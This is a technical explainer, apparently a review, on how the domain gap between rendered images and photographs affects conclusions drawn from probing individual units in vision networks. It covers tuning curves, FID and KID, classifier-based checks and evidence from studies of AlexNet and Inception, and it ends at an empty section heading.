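# The gap between rendered images and photographs when probing units in vision networks

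## Why vision units are shown rendered images, and what the domain gap puts in doubt

A vision network is a program that takes in an image as a grid of coloured pixels and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. Developers set the rules for these calculations by training the network rather than writing them by hand. Training usually uses very large collections of photographs and continues until the last layer produces something useful, such as the name of the object in the picture. To find out what the layers in between compute, many researchers take one small part of the network at a time and test which images make its output go up or down.

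Researchers often probe units in vision networks with computer-generated images of three-dimensional scenes. They can turn a virtual car by ten degrees without changing the road, the light or the paint, which is very hard to do when photographing a real car. But the network learned from photographs, and a computer-generated car differs from a photographed one in ways that may affect how its units respond. A result about the generated images may therefore not hold for photographs.

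### A unit that seems to prefer cars from the side

A *unit* is one channel or neuron of a trained network, and its *activation*, or response, is the number it outputs for a given image. In a convolutional network, a channel applies the same small filter at many positions, so it produces a grid of numbers for each image. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) averages over the grid to get a single number per channel.

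A common hypothesis is that a channel's activation corresponds to the presence of some feature in the image (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*). To find out which feature, researchers usually start by running a large set of photographs through the network and looking at those that activate the channel most.

Suppose a researcher does this for one unit, and the top photographs all show cars from the side. The researcher might guess that the unit prefers side views of cars. To test this more precisely, they can plot the unit's activation against the camera's angle around the car, with 0° for the front, 90° for one side, 180° for the rear and 270° for the other side. This plot is called a *tuning curve*, a term from neuroscience, where researchers draw the same kind of curve for neurons. If the guess is right, the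 curve should peak near 90° and 270°.

The viewing angle in this example is a *scene factor*, a property of the scene that the experimenter can set. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, distinguish factors intrinsic to the object (its category, its colour, and its "style", meaning the particular chair or car) from extrinsic ones, such as viewpoint, lighting and position in the image. A tuning curve plots activation against one scene factor. The researcher has to know that the other factors did not change with it to read the curve as that factor's effect.

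### Why photographs alone cannot settle the matter

The researcher could draw the curve from photographs by grouping pictures of cars by viewing angle and averaging the activations in each group, but the groups differ in more than angle. For example, a unit might have an activation of 5 for any car against a plain background and 1 for any car on a busy street, whatever the angle. If 80% of the side views but only 20% of the front views have a plain background, the averages are 4.2 for side views and 1.8 for front views. The curve then peaks at the side even though viewpoint has no effect on the unit.

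The numbers are invented, but these things do vary together in photographs. Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to tell which of five photograph collections a picture of a car came from, using only the part of the picture that contained the car. It was right 61% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Among the cars most typical of each collection, side views were heavily overrepresented in Caltech-101 and racing cars in ImageNet. If somebody pooled those two collections, a unit with low activations for racing cars could be mistaken for one that responds most to side views. Torralba and Efros attribute such patterns partly to selection bias (a collection overrepresents certain kinds of image) and partly to capture bias (photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways).

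In principle, the researcher could compare only photographs that match in everything except the angle, but in practice there are too few of them. In the car photographs that *Multi-View Priors for Learning Detectors from Sparse Viewpoint Data* (2013) analyses, front and back views dominate and there are few side views. The distribution is even more skewed and sparse for individual types and models of car. The paper's 23 car models and 8 viewpoint groups already give 184 combinations to fill, before the researcher matches the background or the weather.

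Labels are a further obstacle. According to *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016), most datasets of the time either recorded viewpoint coarsely, usually in 8 to 16 classes, or relied on annotators who marked about a dozen points on each object and matched them by hand to a 3D model. Researchers also can't match photographs on a property that nobody recorded. And some properties rarely occur separately in photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of dog eyes, which usually appear with dog faces, so natural images make it hard to tell which of the two drives a unit.

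Researchers can also take controlled photographs by placing an object on a turntable and moving the lamps between shots. This lets them vary each factor separately, at least for small objects. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) describes one large collection, iLab-2M, with two million images and systematic changes of viewpoint, but notes that most datasets with viewpoint labels are either small or give no control over which categories appear from which viewpoints. Aubry and Russell add that collections of controlled photographs are difficult and expensive to make and contain fewer styles of object than online libraries of 3D models.

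### What a renderer does

*Introduction* (2023), the first chapter of a textbook on the rendering system pbrt, defines rendering as "the process of producing an image from the description of a 3D scene". The description lists the objects' shapes and surface materials, the lights, and the camera's position and direction. Researchers call the resulting image a *render*.

*Photorealistic Rendering and the Ray-Tracing Algorithm*, a later part of the same textbook, explains ray tracing, which is one way to turn the description into an image. For each pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene and finds the first surface it hits. After checking whether other objects cast a shadow on that point, it calculates how much light arrives there from each lamp. The material determines how much of this light leaves the surface towards the camera. The program traces more rays to account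 for light that reaches the point after bouncing off other objects.

The researcher draws the car unit's tuning curve by moving the camera in the description and running the program again, keeping everything else in the description the same. The camera can move in very small steps. The renders in *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?*, which were made to train networks rather than to probe them, show each car at one-degree intervals from five heights, for a total of 1,800 images per car. Aubry and Russell, who did probe trained networks, used 36 angles and 485 car models. To do the same with photographs, they would have needed to photograph every car from all 36 angles in the same place and under the same light.

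Researchers value this control for more than viewpoint. *Curve detectors*, an article on units in the network InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines, argues that colour, brightness and texture have little effect on these units, and describes its tests with synthetic images as the most compelling evidence for this. Researchers still use the method on newer networks. Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, used renders to study how eight pretrained models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, encode the direction from which a camera views two objects, though the study examined the combined features of a layer rather than single units.

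Changing only the viewpoint in a scene's description still changes many things in the image. As a camera moves around a pair of objects, the objects shift within the frame, and their apparent size, shading and shadows change. Ding had the renderer adjust the camera for every view so that the centres of both objects stayed on the same two pixels, which removed the shift but left the other changes. A peak at 90° for the car unit could therefore come from the long outline of the car or from the sight of two wheels in a row. Rendered images can show that viewpoint matters to the unit for this scene, but further experiments are needed to find out which visible consequence of viewpoint is responsible.

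### The step from renders to photographs

Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty with real neurons. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *Tuning Landscapes of the Ventral Stream*, note that researchers want to explain responses to natural scenes but generally test neurons with simpler stimuli, often because smoothly varying these lets them measure a tuning curve. Researchers who test vision networks with renders likewise usually want to make claims about responses to photographs.

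It helps to write down exactly what the claim needs. Let *s* stand for everything in a scene other than the viewpoint: the car, its paint, the road, the light. From the renders, the researcher can calculate

D(render) is the activation for a render of *s* from the side minus the activation for a render of *s* from the front, averaged over *s*.

The claim about photographs concerns a different quantity:

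D(photo) is a unit's activation for a photograph of *s* from the side minus its activation for a photograph of *s* from the front, averaged over *s*.

D(photo) is the difference in activation between side and front photographs of the same car, taken in the same place and light. It is not the difference between the average side view and the average front view in a photograph collection, which would also reflect differences in backgrounds and car types. The researcher has measured D(render) but not D(photo), and inferring one from the other requires assuming that viewpoint has the same effect in both kinds of image. The activations themselves need not be equal. If every render gave an activation 2 lower than the corresponding photograph, the subtraction would remove that difference. But if going from photograph to render changes the activations for side views and front views by different amounts,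 the researcher will attribute to viewpoint an effect that comes partly from using renders.

So when someone reports that a unit prefers cars from the side on the strength of renders, the report could mean any of three things, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

- The unit responds this way to these renders. The measurement itself establishes this. A trained network normally gives the same output each time for the same image, so there is little to dispute apart from mistakes in the code.
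- The unit responds this way to renders in general. For this the result has to survive a change of car model, material, light, background and rendering software. A curve from one red hatchback on a grey floor is weak evidence. A curve from 485 cars is much better, although Aubry and Russell gave all of theirs matte surfaces, so that even a curve from their whole set would leave open what happens with shiny paint.
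- The unit responds this way to photographs. This is normally what people want to know, since the network learned from photographs and will mostly have to deal with them. It needs D(photo) to agree with D(render), and more renders of the same kind do nothing to check that.

The same caution applies to negative results. Even if a unit's tuning curve is flat for renders, viewpoint may still strongly affect the unit in photographs. For instance, the unit may depend on the reflection of the road along a car's doors, which the matte renders lack.

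A claim about renders may not hold for photographs because of the *domain gap*, the difference between the distributions of the two kinds of image, either in their pixels or in the activations they produce in a network. Researchers have several ways to measure the gap in activations. *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020), which deals with synthetic driving scenes, divides the gap into two parts. *CARLA2Real* (2024), which deals with images from a driving simulator, makes much the same division and credits it to the chip company NVIDIA.

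The *appearance gap* is the part due to differences in texture, colour, lighting, reflections, and the traces that a camera leaves. For example, *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (2026), on detecting flowers and pods in cowpea plants, points out that a renderer can reproduce all the geometry correctly and still omit the random noise that a camera's sensor adds to a photograph. A render and a photograph of the same *s* then give the network different pixels.

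The *content gap* is the part due to what the images show, including which objects appear, in which poses, against which backgrounds and in what arrangement. Even with a perfect renderer, the average over renders would cover different scenes from the average over photographs. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduces a large library of 3D objects, observes that few people would photograph a television from the floor behind it. The same paper tests networks on objects rendered from random directions against a flat-coloured background, a combination that must be rare among photographs. Similarly, a researcher might turn the car through all 360 degrees in equal steps. This even coverage of angles makes renders attractive for drawing a tuning curve, but it also takes the images away from the mix of views the network was trained on.

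A render that people cannot tell from a photograph may still differ from one in ways that affect a network. Photorealistic rendering aims for images that nobody can distinguish from photographs, but *Photorealistic Rendering and the Ray-Tracing Algorithm* warns that "indistinguishable" is imprecise because it depends on the observer. For example, most photographs that a network meets have been JPEG-compressed, while renders often come in a lossless format. People mostly cannot see the effect of the compression, but it can change how well a classifier performs, so *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* compressed all of its renders before training a network on them.

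## How renders differ from photographs and how the difference is measured

When someone photographs a car, light from everything nearby falls on it, and a lens and sensor capture some of the light that reaches the camera. The camera's software then usually compresses the image. Renderers imitate these steps in simplified form, and the simplifications account for much of the appearance gap. The content gap comes from decisions about what to put in the scene. Researchers can measure both gaps together by comparing the activations that renders and photographs produce in the network they are studying, though each method of comparison misses some differences.

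### What typical renders leave out

Renderers usually represent an object's shape as a mesh of flat polygons and colour its surface with an image, called a texture, wrapped around the mesh. A coarse mesh of a car has corners where a real car is curved, and a low-resolution texture lacks scratches, dirt and grain. According to the survey *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), simulators can narrow the appearance gap with more detailed object models, better renderers and realistic sensor models.

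Matte surfaces, like those of Aubry and Russell's cars, show no highlights or reflections. Many renderers can produce shiny surfaces, but the result may still look different from a photograph. In *Enhancing photorealism enhancement*, Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021) trained a network to make frames from the computer game Grand Theft Auto V resemble Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken mostly in Germany. The network made car paint glossier, smoothed the asphalt and turned parched hills green. These changes give a rough idea of what the game frames lacked, but they reflect differences in content as well as appearance, since the green hills have more to do with the German climate than with photography.

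Game engines have only a fraction of a second to render each frame, so they mostly approximate the light that bounces between objects, such as the light that tints a pale wall beside a red car. According to *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (2026), lighting, materials and textures in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, a newer simulator, still differ systematically from those of real sites.

Renders from the simplest virtual camera have no sensor noise, traces of compression or motion blur, and everything in them is in focus. Richter and colleagues trained their network to imitate each of three collections of driving images. It reproduced the sensor noise of KITTI, the colour saturation of Cityscapes and the fine textures of Mapillary Vistas. So the size of the appearance gap depends partly on which photographs the researcher chooses for comparison.

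Renders also differ from photographs in content. A render made for probing often shows one object in the middle of the frame, on a plain or unrelated background. *Visualization of unrealistic details in synthetic images using feature maps* (Aleksandrov, Kniaz and colleagues, 2025) lists complex backgrounds among the things synthetic images tend to lack. Renders of whole scenes can have arrangements that are implausible or that suit a different place. *Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Virtual KITTI, a rendered dataset in which the positions and poses of objects match those in KITTI, which was recorded in Karlsruhe. The paper points out that they would not match Tokyo, which has heavier traffic and many more high-rise buildings.

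### Comparing one unit's activations

The researcher studying the car unit can start by recording its activation for each image in a set of car photographs and a set of renders. Suppose the photographs give a mean activation of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the renders give a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

The *standardised mean difference*, or Cohen's d, divides the difference between the means by a standard deviation pooled from both sets. Here that standard deviation is √((1² + 0.5²)/2), or about 0.79, so d is (1 − 2)/0.79, or about −1.26. If the activations in each set follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen photograph will activate the unit more than a randomly chosen render about 81% of the time. The division matters because units differ in scale: a drop of 1 is large for a unit whose activations normally vary by 0.1 but negligible for one whose activations vary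 by 50.

Cohen's d says nothing about the renders' narrower spread. The *Fréchet distance* takes in both the mean and the spread. For one unit, its square is

(2 − 1)² + (1 − 0.5)² = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, explain the distance by how much the photographs' activations must change to have the same distribution as the renders'. If both distributions are treated as bell curves, the squared Fréchet distance is the smallest possible average of the squared changes. For example, if the photographs' activations have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the renders' have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average is smallest when every photograph activation is halved.

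### Comparing a whole layer

The same calculation works for many units at once. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the *Fréchet Inception distance*, or FID, for judging image generators. It uses 2,048 activations from a late layer of Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. With p for photographs and r for renders, the formula is

FID = ‖μₚ − μᵣ‖² + Tr(Σₚ + Σᵣ − 2(Σₚ^½ Σᵣ Σₚ^½)^½).

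Each μ is the list of the units' mean activations. Each Σ is a covariance matrix, which contains every unit's variance and how strongly each pair of units varies together. Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With a single unit, the second term becomes σₚ² + σᵣ² − 2σₚσᵣ, or (σₚ − σᵣ)², as in the example. Two image sets may be close together in one network and far apart in another, so somebody probing a network other than Inception should use the activations of the layer under study in this formula.

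FID treats the activations as normally distributed, which they are not. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, note that Inception's activations are never negative and that about 2% of them are typically exactly zero. They propose the *kernel Inception distance*, or KID, which does not assume any particular shape. It starts from a measure of similarity between two images, called a kernel:

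k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³.

Here x and y are the two images' lists of activations, x·y is the sum of their products unit by unit, and d is the number of units (not Cohen's d). The researcher then averages k over pairs of images:

KID = average k for two photographs + average k for two renders − 2 × average k for a photograph and a render.

If renders resemble photographs as much as the images in each set resemble one another, the terms cancel. The averages don't compare any image with itself, which makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it is right on average whatever the number of images. When the true value is zero, an unbiased estimate must sometimes fall below it, so slightly negative values are normal, as *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) explains. Kar and colleagues also call their measure KID, but they use a different kernel and include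 comparisons of images with themselves, so their values are not comparable with those of Bińkowski and colleagues.

For a single unit, KID is three times the squared difference in the mean activation, plus three times the squared difference in the mean of the squares, plus the squared difference in the mean of the cubes. If the car unit's activations are normally distributed, this comes to 3 + 42.19 + 150.06 = 195.25. This figure has no meaningful relation to the 1.25 above. Most of it comes from the difference in the mean of the cubes, which large activations dominate.

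The expansion also shows a limit of KID, which compares no powers higher than cubes. For example, a unit might output either 1 or 3 for photographs, equally often. For renders, it might output 2 three-quarters of the time, and 0 or 4 one-eighth of the time each. Both sets have the same mean, mean square and mean cube, so KID and the Fréchet distance are both zero, even though no photograph gives the same activation as any render.

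A layer's score can also hide a large shift in the unit under study. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units that vary independently, of which 999 contribute 0.01 each to the squared Fréchet distance and the car unit contributes 1.25. The total is 11.24. The total would be the same if every unit contributed 0.01124 and none had shifted noticeably. The problem is worse when the unit's activations vary little, because the formula uses raw activations. A unit with a standard deviation of 0.1 whose mean moves by three standard deviations adds only 0.09, while one with a standard deviation of 10 whose mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation adds 1.

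Lee and Kim compared photographs from the COCO collection with images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. They split the FID of 14.6 into contributions from different directions, which are weighted combinations of the 2,048 activations. The contributions were uneven, with one direction accounting for 24% of the FID. That direction ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, and the generated images lay further towards the simple end (Cohen's d of 0.69). The study did not test renders, but renders of one object on a plain background would plausibly differ from COCO photographs in the same way. In that case, a good part of their FID would come from composition, and better materials or lighting would do little to lower it.

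### Training a classifier to tell them apart

Another check asks whether a second program can recognise renders from the activations alone. The researcher

1. collects equal numbers of photographs and renders and gives them the same size and file format;
2. runs them through the tested network and stores the activations of the layer under study;
3. sets aside some of the images, making sure that no car in this test set also appears in the training set;
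4. trains a simple classifier on the rest to label each list of activations "photograph" or "render";
5. measures its accuracy on the images set aside, where guessing would give 50%.

The third step matters because one car model can supply hundreds of nearly identical renders, which a classifier could learn to recognise individually.

A classifier can detect differences that FID and KID miss, including the one in the example with zero distances, provided it can learn more than a single cut-off. But its accuracy is a poor measure of how large a difference is. If all photographs have a faint trace of compression that renders lack, a classifier might reach 100% accuracy from this trace alone, even if the trace barely affects the car unit. Richter and colleagues trained this kind of classifier on several layers of the VGG network as part of their method for altering game frames. They warn that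 it will use any feature that makes renders and photographs easy to tell apart, such as noise found only in the photographs.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from *feature visualizations*, images that a program adjusts step by step to raise one unit's activation. It correctly classified 99.49% of the test images. Because the classifier worked from pixels, this result shows that the two kinds of image differ, but it doesn't show how much the difference matters to any particular unit.

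Researchers often also present a t-SNE plot, a flat map that shows each image as a dot and places images with similar activations close together where possible. *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields* (2025) uses such maps, each with a numerical index beside it, to illustrate the gap between renders and camera images in the features of a drone's control network. A map helps researchers spot odd groups of images, but it isn't a test, because the layout changes with the method's settings and random starting point. The distance between two clusters on the map also doesn't reliably reflect their distance in the original activations.

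### Photographs also differ from one another

These numbers mean little until the researcher knows what two sets of photographs would score. FID in particular is too high on average when it is computed from a limited number of images. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The two sets should have essentially the same distribution, yet with 10,000 images from each, FID was still about 8.1 and falling as more images were added. KID was close to zero even with 2,000.

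Using the same number of images for every comparison only partly solves the problem. According to *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019), the size of the bias depends on the generator that made the images, so scores at a fixed sample size may still rank two generators wrongly. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a 2,048-dimensional case in which even 50,000 samples reliably gave the wrong order. The estimates also barely varied between samples, which made them look more trustworthy than they were. With renders, the effective sample size is often smaller than the number of images, since 1,800 views of one car vary much less than 1,800 photographs of different cars.

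A researcher needs two baselines to interpret a measured distance between renders and photographs. The first is the distance between two random halves of one photograph collection, each with as many images as the sets in the real comparison. This shows how large a distance chance alone can produce. The second is the distance between two separate photograph collections, which also reflects differences in cameras and subjects. That distance can be considerable, since Torralba and Efros's classifier could often identify which collection a photograph came from. If a classifier separates renders from photographs with 90% accuracy but separates two photograph collections just as well, there is little reason to attribute the difference to rendering.

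*Habitat-GS* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of photographs matters. It compares two ways of rendering scenes for a navigation simulator: conventional meshes, and Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many small soft blobs. The kernel distance between 240 renders of each kind and two pools of 240 photographs came out as follows, using activations from the network CLIP:

| Renders | Distance to InCrowd-VI photographs | Distance to the project's own photographs |
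|---|---|---|
| Gaussian splatting | 0.131 | 0.068 |
| Meshes | 0.186 | 0.123 |

Splatting renders are closer than mesh renders to both pools of photographs. But splatting renders are further from the first pool than mesh renders are from the second, so comparing scores obtained with different photographs could lead someone to conclude that meshes are more realistic. The network DINOv2 gives the same pattern (0.108 for splatting with the first pool, 0.104 for meshes with the second).

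These distances measure how close images are to one collection of photographs, which is a narrower property than realism. *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (2026) compares two ways of altering images from driving simulators and games. Imitating a particular photograph collection usually brought the images closer to that collection than generally improving their geometry and materials did.

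### Matching the content

Suppose the car unit outputs 4 for side views and 1 for all others, in photographs and renders alike. If half the renders but only a fifth of the photographs are side views, the unit's mean output is 2.5 for renders and 1.6 for photographs. The unit seems to respond more strongly to renders, although the rendering has no effect on it. To remove this part of the difference, the researcher can select or reweight the images so that both sets have the same proportion of side views. The researcher can do the same for car type, background and any other labelled property.

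Richter and colleagues describe how, without such matching, a classifier can tell Grand Theft Auto V frames from Cityscapes photographs by what tends to appear in each part of the image. The top of a game frame is much more likely to show sky than the top of a photograph, which often shows trees. The photographs also tend to have a star logo at the bottom, on the bonnet of the recording car. Earlier methods that altered game frames to fool such a classifier put trees in the sky and stars at the bottom of the image.

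Richter and colleagues argue that KID has a similar weakness as a measure of realism. It uses a late layer of Inception, whose activations mostly reflect what an image shows, so a mismatch in layout can raise the score however good the rendering is. Their alternative compares image patches with similar content. Label maps record whether each pixel belongs to a road, a car, the sky and so on. The researchers cut these maps into square patches one-eighth the size of the image and shrink each patch to a 16 × 16 grid of labels. For every patch from the game, they find the photographic patch that agrees with it on the most labels, and keep the pair if more than half of the 256 labels agree. They then calculate the kernel distance between the two sets of patches at five layers of VGG.

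The two measures can give very different results. Richter and colleagues tested an older method that only adjusts the colours of individual pixels. It left KID almost unchanged, at 41.3 compared with 41.4 for the original game frames (all values multiplied by 1,000), but the matched distance at the third of the five VGG layers fell from 917 to 210. Another method raised KID to 56.7 but lowered the matched distance at the second layer from 699 to 47. These results fit their argument that KID mainly reflects content, but don't prove it, because the two measures also use different networks and layers. The matched distances also can't be compared across layers to find the largest gap, because they depend on the scale of each layer's activations.

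A threshold of half the labels is also loose. Two patches can both be mostly "car" while one shows a door and the other a headlamp, a difference that might matter to the car unit. Matched pairs avoid this problem. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compares rendered driving frames one by one with real frames from the same viewpoints, and also reports FID and KID.

### Following the images through the layers

Geirhos and colleagues developed a check with the photograph-to-photograph baseline built in. They made it for feature visualizations, but it could be applied to renders with little change. For each layer, the researcher computes three averages:

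- *a* is the similarity between the activations for two photographs of the same class, for example two cars;
- *b* is the similarity for two photographs of different classes, such as a car and a cat;
- *c* is the similarity for a photograph and a render of the same class.

Similarity is measured by Spearman's correlation, which ranks each image's activations by size and checks how well the two rankings agree. The score for the layer is (*c* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). A score of 1 means that a rendered car resembles a photographed car (*c*) as much as another photographed car does (*a*), and a score of 0 means that it resembles one no more than a photographed cat does (*b*). If *a* is 0.40, *b* is 0.10 and *c* is 0.19, the score is 0.3. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where *a* and *b* differed by less than 0.01, because dividing by such a small number would turn tiny fluctuations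 into large scores.

They checked the network Inception-V1, whose largest layer produces 802,816 numbers per image. They estimated that comparing all pairs of photographs would take about 1,800 years, so they used ten classes and a sample of the pairs. They call the check necessary but not sufficient, because a low score is evidence of a problem but a high score does not rule one out. Aleksandrov and colleagues propose a layer-by-layer comparison specifically for synthetic images, but report no measurements.

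The correlation depends only on how the activations rank, so halving every activation in a layer for renders would change the Fréchet distance but not the correlation. In a convolutional layer, the correlation also compares activations position by position, so a rendered car in the centre of the frame may score badly against photographed cars off to one side unless the researcher crops the photographs first.

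### Small distances and different tuning curves

A unit can have the same distribution of outputs for photographs and renders but different tuning curves. Suppose half the images in each set show a car from the side and half from the front. For photographs the unit outputs 3 for side views and 1 for front views, and for renders it does the reverse. Both sets then produce equal numbers of 3s and 1s, so Cohen's d, the one-unit Fréchet distance and the one-unit KID are all zero, and a classifier using only this unit could do no better than chance at telling renders from photographs. Yet changing the view from front to side raises the unit's output by 2 for photographs and lowers it by 2 for renders.

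A large distance between renders and photographs can be just as misleading. If activations are lower by the same amount for every render, the effect of viewpoint is unchanged. Researchers can check whether the gap varies with viewpoint by comparing renders and photographs separately at each viewpoint, which requires photographs with known viewing angles.

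## Evidence that units respond differently to artificial images

Researchers can tell whether a unit responds more weakly to renders than to photographs, or responds to something else in renders, only by showing it both and comparing its activations. The most detailed study of this kind used flat white shapes, and a more recent one used AI-generated images. Both found clear differences, but neither tested renders of three-dimensional scenes, so much of the evidence about renders is indirect.

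### Flat shapes in AlexNet

In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) asked whether units in AlexNet resemble neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system. AlexNet is a convolutional network from 2012, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It has five convolutional layers (Conv1 to Conv5) followed by three fully connected layers (FC6 to FC8), where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. FC8 has one unit for each of the 1,000 categories into which AlexNet classifies images.

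Neuroscientists had already tested V4 neurons with 362 images, made by showing 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations each. Pospisil and colleagues showed AlexNet the same images as white figures, at most 32 pixels across, on a black background 227 pixels wide. They recorded 22,096 units, using only the central position of each convolutional channel because the other positions apply the same filter. This total includes each step of a layer's calculation separately, so one filter can be counted several times, for example before and after the network replaces negative values with zero. For comparison, they showed the same units 362 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet.

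In the convolutional layers, the range of activations for shapes was on average similar to or larger than the range for photographs. Conv1 had a larger range for shapes because their edges had very high contrast and lined up with parts of its filters. From FC6 onwards, the range for shapes was only about a half to a third of the range for photographs. Making the shapes dimmer or twice as large did not change this overall pattern. At AlexNet's final output, some photographs gave one category a high probability, but none of the shapes did.

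Pospisil and colleagues suggest that units in the later layers depend on combinations of properties typical of a category, which plain shapes lack. A golf ball, for instance, has a round outline but also dimples and often grass around it.

Across all layers, 13% of units gave an activation of zero for every shape, and another 7% gave a non-zero activation for only one of the 362 images. But many units also responded to few of the photographs, so artificial images do not fully explain the 13%.

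### The best photograph against the best shape

Pospisil and colleagues then looked more closely at the units that behaved most like V4 neurons. Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. The researchers fitted a model of this tuning to each unit's activations and measured whether the unit still preferred the same shapes when the shapes moved to another position. They picked the ten units in each layer from Conv2 to FC8 that did best on the two measures combined.

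For each of these units, they divided the highest activation for any of 50,000 photographs by the highest activation for any shape. The average ratio was about 2 in Conv2 to Conv4, between 4 and 5 in FC6 and FC7, and more than 8 in FC8. Only two of the selected units responded more strongly to a shape than to every photograph. Both were Conv4 units that respond to bright circular regions, and the shape was a large circle.

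The ratios favour photographs partly because there were more of them. The highest activation among 50,000 images will usually exceed the highest among 362, even if both sets come from the same distribution. If a unit's activations follow a bell curve centred on zero, the expected maximum for the larger set is about 1.4 times that for the smaller one. If they follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, it is about 1.8 times. So a ratio of 2 in Conv2 to Conv4 is weak evidence that those units respond better to photographs, and the comparison with equal numbers of images found no such advantage in the convolutional layers. The ratios in the fully connected layers are harder to explain by the number of images, and they are consistent with the equal-sized comparison, which found that shapes produced a narrower range of activations there.

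### Whether the tuning for shapes carried over to photographs

A weaker response would matter less if the unit still responded to the same property. Pospisil and colleagues checked whether it did by looking at the photographs that most raised and most lowered each selected unit's activation. They also used a visualization method that traces an activation back to the parts of the photograph that contributed to it.

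In Conv2, the description based on shapes was misleading. One unit responded most to shapes with a sharp point at the upper left, and the curvature model predicted its activations well, with a correlation of 0.78. In photographs, however, the unit responded most to lines at one orientation, whether or not they belonged to an object's outline. The pointed shapes had activated it because they contained long edges at that orientation. Another Conv2 unit responded to the texture of a bedspread or a chair cushion as strongly as to the boundary of an object. Plain white shapes have no texture, so they could not have revealed this.

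The results were better in Conv3 to Conv5, where many of the selected units responded to object boundaries in photographs. One Conv3 unit responded to the rounded lower edges of light objects, particularly dogs' paws. A Conv5 unit responded to upward-facing points such as wolves' ears and steeples. Other units responded to whole circles, including one in Conv4 for which the most strongly activating photographs showed vehicle wheels.

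In the fully connected layers, the shapes gave useful hints despite the weak activations. The FC8 units for ping-pong balls and bathing caps responded most to shapes with rounded tops, while those for foxes and wolves responded to shapes with a hollow between two upward points. Pospisil and colleagues therefore argue in their reply to the paper's reviewers that artificial images can be informative even when they produce only a small part of a unit's activation range. They also acknowledge that for some units, results with shapes seemed unrelated to results with photographs.

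This check covered ten units per layer and relied on people's judgement of what the top photographs had in common. It did not measure a tuning curve for curvature in photographs. It does show that activation strength is a poor guide to whether a finding will carry over to photographs, since the Conv2 units responded strongly to shapes for a different reason than the one inferred from the curvature model.

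Flat white shapes are a more extreme case than renders of three-dimensional objects. A rendered car has shading, colour, windows and correctly placed wheels. Renders would probably cause a smaller drop in the later layers than flat shapes do, but the AlexNet results cannot show how much smaller, or whether the drop would disappear.

### Photographed and rendered streets, layer by layer

Virtual KITTI recreates five of KITTI's video sequences in the Unity game engine, so renders can be compared with real footage of the same scenes. In *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2025) ran images from KITTI, Virtual KITTI and the improved Virtual KITTI 2 through a ResNet, a convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. They used t-SNE to map the activations in several layers. In shallow layers, images from the same dataset tended to lie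 together. In deeper layers, images of the same scene moved closer together, whichever dataset they came from.

The only evidence for this is a visual map, and the paper doesn't measure how strongly the images group by dataset or by scene. The marker shapes on the map stand for scenes according to the paper's text, but for weather conditions according to the caption. Yao and colleagues report numerical distances between the datasets, but these come from a network they had trained further to separate real images from rendered ones, so they don't describe the original ResNet.

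If the pattern is right, it may seem to contradict the AlexNet study, where shapes and photographs differed most in strength in the *later* layers. But the two studies measured different things. An invented example with two units per layer shows how both results could hold at once. Each cell gives the activations of the two units:

| Image | Shallow layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of scene 1 | 9 and 1 | 10 and 0 |
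| Photograph of scene 2 | 8 and 2 | 0 and 10 |
| Render of scene 1 | 1 and 9 | 5 and 0 |
| Render of scene 2 | 2 and 8 | 0 and 5 |

In the shallow layer, photographs and renders both produce activations from 1 to 9. Yet the two photographs are close to each other and far from the renders, because one unit responds to something common in photographs and the other to something common in renders. In the deep layer, the renders produce only half the range that the photographs do, but each render is nearer to the photograph of the same scene (a distance of 5) than to the render of the other scene (about 7). A map would therefore group these images by dataset in the shallow layer and by scene in the deep layer, even though the strength of the response differs between photographs and renders only in the deep layer.

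If a deep layer groups images by scene, differences between scenes outweigh the difference between renders and photographs there, but the layer's units may still respond less strongly to renders. The studies also used different networks and very different images, which could account for some of the contrast between their results.

Using their layer-by-layer check, Geirhos and colleagues found a large difference in early layers for feature visualizations, another kind of artificial image. Throughout the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers, activations for a visualization of a class were only about as similar to activations for photographs of that class as activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. Feature visualizations look much stranger than a rendered street, so this result is weak evidence about the size of the effect for renders.

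### Photographs and AI-generated copies

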